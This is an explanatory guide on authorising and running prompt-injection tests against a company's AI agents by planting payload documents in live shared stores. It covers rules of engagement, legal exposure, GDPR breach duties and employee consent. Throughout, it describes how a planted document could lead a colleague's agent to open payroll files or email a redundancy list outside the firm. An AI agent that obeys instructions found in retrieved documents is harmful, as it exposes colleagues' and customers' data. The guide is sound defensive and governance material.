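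A second test tenant lets the company study the ordinary routes between organisations. AI in Testing Daily's *Dual-Tenant Verification and 404 Anti-Enumeration Oracles in AI-Generated APIs* (2026) recommends a similar arrangement for software that serves many customers. A test in which one user owns all the data will pass even if the software never checks who owns what, so testers need a second customer who should be refused. When testing an agent, the second tenant can stand in for an auditor's firm. The tester can invite a guest from it, share a channel or forward a planted email, then see whether the payload works on the other side. This involves no real partner, and the tester can clean up both tenants.

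Besides the usual limits of a replica, the test tenant lacks the company's real outside relationships. The company may have hundreds of guests and dozens of shared channels, and testers can recreate only the ones somebody remembers. Microsoft also introduces new features gradually, so the two tenants may behave differently on the same day. The tester should record the agent's version and settings in both tenants, and repeat any test that gives a surprising result a week later.

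The company also has to pay for extra licences and keep the test tenant's settings in line with the main tenant's. But when the test ends, it can close the whole test tenant, which removes the accounts, files and chat logs together, without anyone having to search through colleagues' work. Closing the tenant won't recall an email that has already left it.

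## Who must authorise the test, and on what terms?

Before a tester uploads anything, someone with authority over the live store and someone with authority over the data in it should both agree in writing. In a small firm, they may be the same person. In a larger one, the head of security can usually approve an attack on the firm's own systems, but may have no right to approve one on a folder the firm shares with its auditor.

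### What penetration-testing norms require

The most useful norms for authorising a test are older than AI agents. The NIST guide quoted earlier, *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), recommends a written plan for every test. The plan lists the systems testers may attack, those they must leave alone, and any forbidden activities. It also covers how to handle sensitive data and what to do if something goes wrong. Rules of engagement can replace the plan or add to it, and they authorise things that company policy normally forbids, such as breaking into a server. At a minimum, the test team's leader and a senior manager should sign them.

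The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) is a guide by experienced testers. Its *Pre-engagement Interactions* tells testers not to start until the customer has signed a permission document. They should also check that the customer owns every target, because a customer can't give permission on behalf of its outside providers. Each emergency contact should be reachable in two ways at any hour.

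Both guides limit what testers may take. PTES suggests proving access to a sensitive file with a screenshot of its name and permissions, without opening it. If an incident occurs, Scarfone and colleagues recommend that testing stop until the company has dealt with it and approved a restart, though often only the systems involved need to be paused.

Most of this advice also suits a planted document, but some of it assumes that testers are attacking a machine.

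| What the norms ask for | Why it falls short for shared text | What the firm should write instead |
|---|---|---|
| **Targets listed by network address** | Thousands of files share one address, and the agent chooses which to read | The exact folder, and every account and agent that can read it |
| **Addresses of the testers' machines**, so that defenders can recognise the test | If a colleague's agent obeys the payload, the action comes from the colleague's account | The marker in each planted document, and a register that defenders can check |
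| **Testing hours**, often in the evening | The document stays in the store between sessions, and scheduled agents may run at night | Upload and expiry times, and the expected exposure window |
| **A halt to testing** | Agents can still retrieve the text after the testers stop | Steps for withdrawing the text, and how long they took in rehearsal |
| **Proof of access without opening the file** | The agent may open a file and quote it before a tester can intervene | A test account that can't read anything confidential |
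| **A waiver for crashes and instability** | A false figure in a forecast isn't a crash | Who corrects the harm, and who pays for it |

A firm that borrows a standard template should also check that its list of forbidden activities doesn't rule out steps the test needs. Scarfone and colleagues give creating and modifying files as examples of what a plan might prohibit, and a tester can't plant a document without creating a file.

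Newer guides cover AI directly. In 2025, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, released its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*, and the Cloud Security Alliance released an *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide*. NIST's 2024 profile on generative AI also recommends red-teaming. These guides are useful for deciding what to test, such as whether an attacker can poison an agent's memory, but the older norms are still the better starting point for deciding who must sign.

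### Financial firms that must test live systems

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 26 requires selected firms to carry out a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, on the live production systems that support their critical or important functions rather than on a replica. The test imitates real attackers who pose a genuine threat, according to the *DORA* page of Austria's financial regulator, the FMA. Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026) reports that around 80 banking groups had been told by June 2026 that they must run one.

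Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), a small control team inside the firm manages the test without telling the defenders, because people who expect an attack are more alert. Only the control team, the firm's management body, the outside specialists and the authority overseeing the test may know about it, and they use a code name where possible. If the defenders notice the attack and start to escalate their response, the control team must contain the escalation. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), written for large banks, adds that at least one member of the control team should be able to see what the defenders detect.

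The management body approves the scope, and the authority must then approve it. Under the ECB's guide, the management body remains accountable for the safety of the test, even if it delegates the work. The leader of the control team can suspend testing if it threatens data or critical services. The ECB can end a test that breaks the rules and require the bank to repeat it.

Before the attack begins, the control team must assess the risks, including corrupted data, harm to third parties and incomplete restoration. Outside testers normally need insurance that covers misconduct and negligence, five references, and a team of at least three led by someone with five years' experience. Afterwards they must remove their malware, securely delete any passwords they obtained and deal with possible breach notifications. The regulation also requires "scope and date kill switches", presumably controls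 that disable an attack tool outside the agreed systems or after a set date. A planted document can't disable itself this way, so it needs the separate removal job described earlier.

These rules show that authorities can require live testing and hold named people responsible for it, but they are weaker evidence that it's safe. The European Commission warns of crashes and of lost, altered or disclosed data, and the regulation gives no figures for how often these happen. At the Eurofi discussion, an official describing Denmark's experience since 2019 said that live tests provide insights traditional testing can't, though this is informed opinion rather than a measured result.

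The regulation also doesn't require anyone to plant a document for an AI agent. A bank could include one in its test, but shouldn't leave it in place throughout the active phase, which lasts at least 12 weeks. At the invented firm's rate of two retrievals per working day, colleagues' agents would retrieve a file open to all 300 finance staff about 120 times in 12 weeks.

A firm outside these rules has no authority checking its plan. It can still copy their most useful parts: approval from a level above the test team, a small group that can see the alerts, and one person with clear power to suspend the test.

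### The testers who were arrested with a contract

In 2019, the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the firm Coalfire to test its security. That September, two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County Courthouse at night and set off an alarm. They showed their authorisation papers to the deputies who responded, and the matter seemed resolved, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). Six law enforcement officials told the men they were free to go, according to *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026).

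Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived and had them charged with felony burglary. He insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that only he could authorise such a test.

SC Magazine's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers* reports that the client, the Judicial Branch, confirmed it had hired Coalfire to look for weaknesses in its electronic records, but said it hadn't intended or anticipated forced entry into a building. Slashdot's *County Pays $600,000 To Pentesters It Arrested For Assessing Courthouse Security* quotes an Ars Technica report that Coalfire's testers had written authorisation for red-team exercises. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) says this authorisation covered physical tests at five locations. So there were two disputes, one about what the client had agreed to and one about whether it had the right to agree.

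The county reduced the charges to trespassing in October and later dropped them, according to Business Record's *Dallas County drops charges against pentesting employees testing courthouse security*. De Mercurio and Wynn sued for wrongful arrest and defamation, and settled for $600,000 on 21 January 2026, more than six years after the arrests. The settlement doesn't decide who had authority over the courthouse. The two men say it confirms that their work was authorised, while Reason reports that Leonard still called their actions illegal after the county dropped the charges.

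### Who can give permission in a shared workspace?

A shared workspace can have many owners. In the invented firm, the IT manager controls SharePoint, the finance director is responsible for the finance site, and the head of personnel is responsible for payroll. The auditor may own the working papers she uploads, and clients' contracts may restrict what the firm does with their files. A subsidiary that uses the same workspace may be a separate company with its own directors. The cloud provider also has its own terms. Approval from these parties does not settle whether employees must be told about the test or agree to it.

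Authorisation is harder with an agent because it isn't confined to the folder where it found the payload. If the finance director approves a planted document on his site and the document makes the agent open a payroll file, the test has reached data he had no authority over. The firm would need permission from the owners of everything the test account can read. It's usually easier to cut the account's access until only one or two people need to sign.

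The Iowa case also suggests consulting the people who would respond to an alarm, since the deputies accepted the testers' papers but the sheriff didn't. Before the test, its leader should show the signed rules to each data owner and to the manager on call, and ask whether they would accept those rules if an alarm went off at two in the morning. An objection raised then can be resolved in a meeting.

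### Unauthorised-access law

Salesforce's *Plan Your Presentation Testing Engagement* warns that unauthorised testing is illegal under laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, even if the tester means no harm. That's a sensible working rule, though the Act is narrower. Its main offences involve intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a database for an improper purpose hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use it.

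An employee who puts a harmless file in a folder she is allowed to edit therefore probably faces little legal risk under that part of the Act. The risk is much higher if her payload makes a colleague's agent open files that she can't open herself. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent lawsuits.

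Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to data, if the person knows the access is unauthorised. This wording could cover a payload that makes an agent fetch a file. Access is unauthorised if the person isn't entitled to control it and has no consent from somebody who is. A signature from the wrong manager might therefore not count as consent, although a tester who honestly relied on it could argue that she didn't know her access was unauthorised. The firm should get legal advice for each country where it works or stores the data.

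### When does a mistake become a notifiable data breach?

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. It can be accidental, and the data doesn't have to leave the company. If an accountant's AI agent emails the testers a list of employees about to lose their jobs, the company has probably had a breach, even though it approved the test.

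The firm must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, the firm must usually tell the people affected as well. It must also keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't report. Outside testers who process personal data for the firm must tell it about a breach without undue delay.

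| What happened in the test | Is it a personal data breach? | What the firm probably has to do |
|---|---|---|
| **A colleague's agent reads the payload and ignores it** | Probably not, if no personal data was affected | Record it as a test incident |
| **The redundancy list reaches the testers' mailbox, and nobody opens it** | Yes | Record the breach, and notify the authority unless the firm can show that a risk is unlikely |
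| **Testers read the list and discuss it with colleagues** | Yes | Notify the authority, and probably the people on the list |
| **The list reaches an unknown person outside the firm** | Yes | Notify the authority and the people on the list |

The 72 hours include weekends, so a firm that learns of a breach at 16:00 on Friday has until 16:00 on Monday. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting reports to high-risk breaches. The firm should check which version is in force before it writes its rules.

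### Rules of engagement for the invented firm

Suppose the firm has found a payload that works in a replica and has timed its index with a harmless control document. It now wants to know whether its agent follows the payload's instructions when it reads them alongside real files. The rules for this test could fit on two pages.

| Subject | What the firm agrees |
|---|---|
| **Location** | One new folder on the finance site, with no guests or connectors. Existing files, mailboxes and chat channels are off limits. |
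| **Accounts** | One test account can open the planted document, the travel policy and last year's published accounts. A second, with ordinary finance access, never opens the payload. |
| **Allowed effect** | The agent may add a marker to its answer. The payload must not ask it to send, share, change, delete or remember anything. |
| **Time** | The tester uploads a harmless placeholder on Monday. The payload is in the file only between 9:00 and 17:00 on Tuesday, and the removal job deletes the file at 17:00. |
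| **Approvers** | The head of security approves the attack, the finance director approves the use of his site and files, and the IT manager approves the accounts and permissions. The rules give each person's name, deputy and two telephone numbers. |
| **Advice** | The data protection officer and a lawyer review the rules before anyone signs. |
| **Test records** | Conversations go into a restricted folder that no agent indexes. The rules name who can open them and when the firm will delete them. |

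The test leader can't also be an approver. Any change to the folder, accounts, payload or times, even a small extension, needs new signatures, because people will remember a telephone agreement differently after an accident.

The whole security team should know about the test, since the firm is testing the agent and gains nothing from surprising them. The security desk also needs access to the register.

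If the firm later wants to test its defenders, it can limit who in the team knows about the test to the head of security, the test leader and one analyst who sees the alerts. The analyst should compare every alert with the register before attributing it to the test. If the marker, account or time doesn't match, the team should treat the alert as a real attack, because a real attacker could strike on the same day.

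**Stop conditions.** Anyone who knows about the test can stop it without asking permission. It must stop if:

- an account other than the test account retrieves the planted document;
- the agent does anything except answer the question and add the marker;
- real confidential or personal data appears in an answer;
- someone changes the folder's permissions;
- the logs or the removal job stop working;
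- a colleague reports the document, or the team suspects a real intruder.

Someone has to check for these conditions often. If a permissions mistake opened the folder to all 300 staff, their agents would retrieve the file about once every four working hours. With one log check per eight-hour day, the first retrieval would go unnoticed for four hours on average, and about one more would happen in that time. Checking every 15 minutes would cut the average delay to 7.5 minutes and the expected number of further retrievals to 0.03, if the logs are up to date.

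The head of security and the finance director must both approve a restart, and only after the team has found the cause.

**The first hour.** Suppose that at 11:00 the logs show that an accountant's agent has read the planted document. The firm should then do the following:

1. **By 11:05, withdraw the text.** The tester ends her sessions, replaces the payload with harmless text and then deletes the file. An administrator removes its address from search. The test leader notes the time, in case the 72-hour limit applies.
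2. **By 11:15, stop any further effects.** The IT manager pauses the accountant's agent and its scheduled tasks. The analyst saves the logs and checks whether anyone else's agent retrieved the file.
3. **By 11:25, telephone the accountant.** The test leader explains what happened, makes clear that she did nothing wrong, and tells her which answer not to use. He asks whether she has copied it or sent it to anyone.
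4. **By 11:40, secure any exposed data.** If real data has reached the testers, they leave it unopened and the IT manager restricts access to it. If it has gone outside the firm, the head of security contacts the recipient and, if another customer's data is involved, the cloud provider.
5. **By 12:00, decide what the firm must report.** The data protection officer advises on whether there has been a personal data breach and how serious the risk is. The head of security records the decision, tells the other approvers and gives the cleanup owner a list of derived copies to find.

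The team should rehearse these steps with a harmless control document before the test. The firm can then find problems in advance, such as days when the administrator who can remove a file from search isn't working.

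## Must employees be told, or asked for consent?

A company should normally tell its staff in advance that it tests its AI agents. It doesn't need each person's consent if only test accounts can reach the planted document. An employee asked to lend her own mailbox to the test should be free to refuse. If the document could reach colleagues who never agreed, the company should restrict access before the test, because telling them doesn't make the risk acceptable.

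### Three groups of people

| Who the test affects | Can they consent? | Is notice enough? | Would notice spoil the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff who take part**, such as a volunteer who lends her mailbox | Yes, if refusing costs them nothing | No, they should agree to the particular test | Rarely, though they may word their requests more carefully |
| **Staff whose agents may read the planted document** | Not in practice, because every one of them would have to agree | Only if exposure is unlikely and would do little harm | No, unless the test is about how staff react |
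| **People whose data may surface**, such as customers or employees named in a file | Rarely, because nobody knows in advance whose data the agent will open | No, the company should keep their data out of reach | No |

At the invented firm, 300 people can open the finance site. If each has a 99% chance of agreeing to a test, independently of the others, the chance that all 300 agree is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

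If an employee volunteers her mailbox for testing, her consent doesn't cover the messages that customers and colleagues sent her.

### Telling staff doesn't warn the agent

Announcing a planted-document test at a staff meeting doesn't ruin it, because the test targets the agent, which doesn't receive the announcement. A phishing simulation targets the employees themselves, so warning them that morning would ruin it.

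An emailed announcement is different because it lands in mailboxes that agents search. If the test account receives a copy, its agent might retrieve the announcement alongside the payload and become more cautious, so the tester should leave the test accounts off the mailing list. She should also leave the markers and filenames out of the announcement. Otherwise, curious colleagues will ask their agents about the file, and her later searches for stray copies will keep finding the announcement.

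Telling employees about the testing might also make them word their requests more carefully for a while. The tester can avoid this effect by using requests made before the announcement.

### The arguments on each side

The best argument for testing without everyone's consent is that the company has a duty to the people whose data its agent can read. Article 32 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires appropriate security, including regular testing where appropriate. If any employee could veto a test, an untested agent would still have access to customers' records. This argument supports testing in general, but the company still has to justify putting a payload in the live store.

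Supporters of testing without consent can also say that the risk is minimal, which is believable if the folder is restricted and the payload only adds a marker to an answer. Asking for consent may also achieve little, because few employees will feel free to refuse their employer. A company that has collected signed consent forms might also feel entitled to take more risk.

Opponents object that a planted budget is deceptive because it puts invented facts where colleagues expect real ones. Someone who discovers it may stop trusting the folder, or dismiss a real attack as another test. Employees also bear the risk, while the benefits of a safer agent go mostly to the company and its customers. For example, an accountant might repeat a false figure to the finance director and be embarrassed.

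These objections are strong when the file is open to all 300 staff and much weaker when only two test accounts can open it.

### What the Menlo Report would allow

*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) adapted older American principles for medical and behavioural research to computing. Under these principles, researchers should respect people's right to decide for themselves, balance benefits against harms, share the burdens fairly, obey the law and be open about their methods. The US Department of Homeland Security, which funded the report, has since archived it without a replacement. The report doesn't bind a company testing its own software, but it is useful here because it also covers people who are affected by a study but aren't its subjects.

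The report sets out four conditions, taken from US research rules, under which an ethics board can waive informed consent.

| Condition for a waiver | File open to 300 finance staff | File open only to two test accounts |
|---|---|---|
| **The risk is no more than minimal** | Hard to meet if the payload makes an agent send data | Met, if the restriction works and the payload is harmless |
| **The waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare** | Doubtful, because testers may have to read colleagues' requests | Met, if the agent can't reach confidential data |
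| **The research would be impracticable without the waiver** | Not met if a restricted test would answer the same question | Hardly arises, because no bystander takes part |
| **People get an explanation afterwards, where appropriate** | Possible, once the testers know who was affected | A short summary to staff is enough |

People can disagree about what counts as "minimal" risk. Dittrich and colleagues suggest that boards compare a study's risks with what people experience in normal computer use. An agent that writes a poor summary falls within normal office life, but one that emails the redundancy list to strangers goes beyond it.

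The third condition is the hardest for a company to meet. Collecting 300 signatures is impractical, but that doesn't justify a waiver if the company could run the test without involving those 300 people.

*Incomplete Disclosure & Deception*, William & Mary's university guidance for researchers, prohibits deception that exposes participants to more risk than they would have accepted if they had known everything. A tester can apply the same standard by asking whether the accountant would have objected if shown the whole plan.

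### The flawed Linux patches

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could hide a flaw in a small, apparently helpful change to Linux, the open-source operating system. They sent patches from anonymous Gmail accounts to the developers who review such changes. In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), they and a colleague explained that they hadn't asked permission because the reviewers would then have been "on the lookout".

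The programme committee of IEEE S&P (2021), the security conference that had accepted their paper, later investigated. Three of the patches were faulty, and none of those entered Linux. Developers rejected them for various reasons, not necessarily because of the hidden flaws. The committee says developers accepted a fourth, valid patch, but the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) says all four were stopped at review. The committee concluded that the experiments didn't convincingly support the paper's main claims.

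The researchers went to their university's ethics board only after IEEE S&P had accepted the paper. The board decided that the work wasn't research on human subjects, but the conference's committee found that the researchers had given the board too little detail. Committee members disagreed about whether the Linux developers counted as research subjects, but had no doubt that the study violated the autonomy of people it affected indirectly. They also believed that an experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as good scientifically and much less risky. The researchers withdrew the paper.

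In April 2021, the same group sent Linux more patches, which it said were honest work. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable version of Linux, banned the whole university from contributing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. More than 80 developers then had to review the university's earlier patches, Sharma reported in *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. The researchers said those patches had nothing to do with the experiment. Employees who find one fake budget might likewise spend days rechecking real ones.

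The comparison with a planted document fails because Wu and Lu were testing people who didn't work for their university, whereas a company that plants a document is testing software in a store it controls. The company's test is easier to justify, but the company can't use the researchers' excuse for secrecy, because telling the accountants wouldn't alert the agent.

Readers of LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) argued about how serious the deception was. One said it was like an employer's phishing tests, annoying but hardly a grave wrong. Another replied that a senior manager will have approved those tests, and that staff have usually accepted terms allowing security monitoring. That is good reason to think the tests are authorised, but weaker evidence that staff consent to them, because few people read such terms and nobody can negotiate them.

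### A false Ebola alert

On Sunday 18 August 2024, the information security team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, sent faculty, staff and student employees a phishing simulation with the subject line "Emergency Notification: Ebola Virus Case on Campus". The email said that an employee had caught the virus after visiting South Africa.

UC Santa Cruz's *Phishing email with misleading health information* (2024) corrected the story the same day. On Monday, the head of information security apologised for causing unnecessary panic and potentially undermining trust in public health messages, according to Lookout Santa Cruz. Alicia Riley, a public health researcher who teaches about Ebola, told the newspaper that she at first believed the email. When she reported it, she received a reply with the "good news" that she had spotted a simulation.

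Hughey (2024) explained the team's choice in *Update on phishing scams and cybersecurity*, telling staff that the simulation was based on a real incident. But an employee who believes that a deadly disease has reached her workplace is just as frightened whether or not criminals have used the story before. The university ran phishing simulations periodically, but that didn't make this one acceptable. A company that has told staff to expect tests still has to choose the content carefully.

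A planted travel budget is much less alarming and wouldn't go to the whole workforce at once, but it is harder to correct in one respect. The university could send its correction to everyone who had received the email, but if a false figure from the budget ends up in someone's forecast, the firm may not know who has read it.

### Phishing nearly 20,000 hospital staff

Employers often run phishing simulations, and a study at UC San Diego Health illustrates a more careful approval process. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) analysed simulated phishing emails that the hospital system sent to 19,789 employees over eight months in 2023. The hospital randomly divided staff into five groups. Four received different kinds of training if they clicked on a link, and the fifth saw only an error page that didn't mention phishing.

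Employees knew that the hospital ran simulations but not when. The hospital assured them that the results wouldn't affect their employment. Its security, legal and research compliance teams approved the work. Nobody received an explanation afterwards apart from the training page, so people in the fifth group could click on a fake link without learning that it was a test.

The university's ethics board ruled that the study wasn't human-subjects research, because the data already existed and the researchers received it without names. That ruling covered the analysis, so it doesn't show that a board would have approved sending the emails, which was the part that affected staff.

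Ho and colleagues argue that their study added very little risk because the hospital was already running simulations. A company planting its first document can't make that argument because its employees have never faced the risk before. The data from an agent test is also more revealing. The researchers saw clicks and the time people spent on a training page, whereas an agent's logs may show that an employee asked about sick pay or a colleague's salary.

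The benefits were small. On average, trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. A company that weighs benefits against harms shouldn't assume that a test is useful because it is common practice. Before it plants anything, it should write down which decision the result could change.

The emails' success rates also show why testers are tempted by upsetting subjects. About 31% of recipients clicked on a message about holiday policy, compared with under 2% for one about an Outlook password. The temptation is easier to resist with a planted document, because the agent has no personal stake in the subject and the tester can choose one that her colleagues don't care about.

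### Consent and legitimate interest under the GDPR

The GDPR applies to a test only if the test uses personal data. Logs of an accountant's questions contain personal data, as do many of the real files an agent might open, but an invented budget does not.

Consent is usually a poor legal basis for using employees' data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, says in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) that employees are unlikely to be able to refuse their employer without fearing the consequences. Their consent is valid only in exceptional cases where refusing has no adverse consequences for them. In the board's example, a film crew is working in an office, and anyone who doesn't want to be filmed gets an equivalent desk elsewhere. A volunteer test could work the same way if employees who decline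 carry on with their jobs as usual.

Most private companies would instead rely on legitimate interest, which doesn't require consent. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), adopted in final form on 10 November, set three conditions. The company must have a legitimate interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The company should assess and document all three before it starts.

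Security easily meets the first condition, because the GDPR names network and information security as an example. The second is harder to meet, because the company can't use the data on this basis if it could reasonably achieve its aim just as effectively in a less intrusive way. The EDPB's 2024 draft of the guidelines said that being useful isn't the same as being necessary. So if a replica would answer the question equally well, a live test that reads colleagues' data probably fails the second condition, before the company's interests are even weighed against theirs.

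The third condition depends partly on what employees reasonably expect. They may expect the security team to check logs for intruders, but not to read their questions to an AI assistant because a test has gone wrong. PPC Land reports that, in an EDPB digest of cases, most organisations that relied on legitimate interest failed to meet this condition. Those cases had reached regulators, so they don't show how often ordinary companies fail.

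A company that relies on legitimate interest must still tell people about the processing and the interest it is pursuing, and they have a right to object. A general notice can do this without giving the date of the test. For health data, trade union membership and some other sensitive categories, legitimate interest alone isn't enough, so the tester should keep personnel and medical files out of the agent's reach.

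**Impact assessments.** Article 35 of the GDPR requires a written data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. Under EU regulators' 2017 guidance, processing that shows two of nine warning signs usually needs an assessment. The signs include systematic monitoring, new technology, and data about people who can't easily refuse, such as employees. A live test that logs colleagues' use of an AI agent could show all three. A test confined to two test accounts and invented data may show only the new technology, but a short assessment is still worth writing because the company has to explain in it why it can't use a replica instead.

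### Works councils in Germany

In Germany, employees in workplaces with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council to represent them. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't intend to use it that way. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

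Logs that show what each employee asked an agent, and when, probably fall under this rule. If the company already has an agreement with the council about its AI assistant, that agreement may forbid using the logs for a security test. A test that records only the activity of test accounts is much less likely to need the council's approval. The tester should still ask the council, because if there were a mistake with permissions, she would be looking at her colleagues' logs within minutes.

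The works council can approve a test without the whole workforce knowing the date, which is especially useful when the company wants to see how staff react. The test must still meet the GDPR's requirements, even with the council's approval. In December 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that agreements between employers and works councils must meet them too.

### Which practice fits which test?

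| Practice | What it achieves | Where it falls short | Which test it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Individual consent** from everyone affected | Gives each person a say | Employees may feel unable to refuse, and one refusal stops the test | One that uses a few named employees' mailboxes or past requests |
| **Advance general notice** | Reaches everybody and lets them ask questions or object | Doesn't reduce anyone's exposure | Every live test, and sufficient alone when only test accounts can open the file |
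| **Volunteers only** | Limits the planted document to people who know about it | Volunteers may be more careful than their colleagues, and their files contain other people's data | One that needs real employees' agents and everyday requests |
| **Explanation afterwards** | Lets people correct mistakes and complain | Comes after any harm | One that measures staff reactions, or that reached a bystander by accident |

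For its restricted test, the invented firm could send this notice: "Between January and March, we will test our AI agent with a few labelled documents that contain invented information. Only test accounts should be able to open them. If you see one, don't use it, and call the security desk. We won't use the results to assess anyone's work. If you object to how we use your data, contact the data protection officer."

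If the firm needs volunteers, someone other than their manager should invite them, and managers shouldn't learn who declined. The planted document should go in a folder that only the volunteers can open. Volunteers should be able to leave at any time, so the tester must be able to remove one person's access without ending the test.

If the firm wants to know whether staff would notice a hijacked agent, it can still send the notice above. Three months contain about 65 working days, so an employee who has read the notice has little reason to expect a strange message on any given day. The firm should explain the test the same day, before anybody acts on the message or warns a customer about it.

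Employees need to be told about a planted document if they have relied on it. An accountant who has copied an invented hotel bill into her forecast needs to know, however annoyed she will be. *The Menlo Report* describes an argument for not telling people afterward that they were deceived in phishing research, because learning this might hurt them more than a real attack would. That argument can't justify silence about a planted document.

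With the explanation, the firm should also give her some control over her data. Under the University of Antwerp's guidance on deception, participants should be able to withdraw their data once they know what a study was really about. The firm can offer to delete the accountant's questions from the test report. It may have to keep the security log, particularly if the incident was a data breach. The firm should tell her who can read the log and when it will be deleted.
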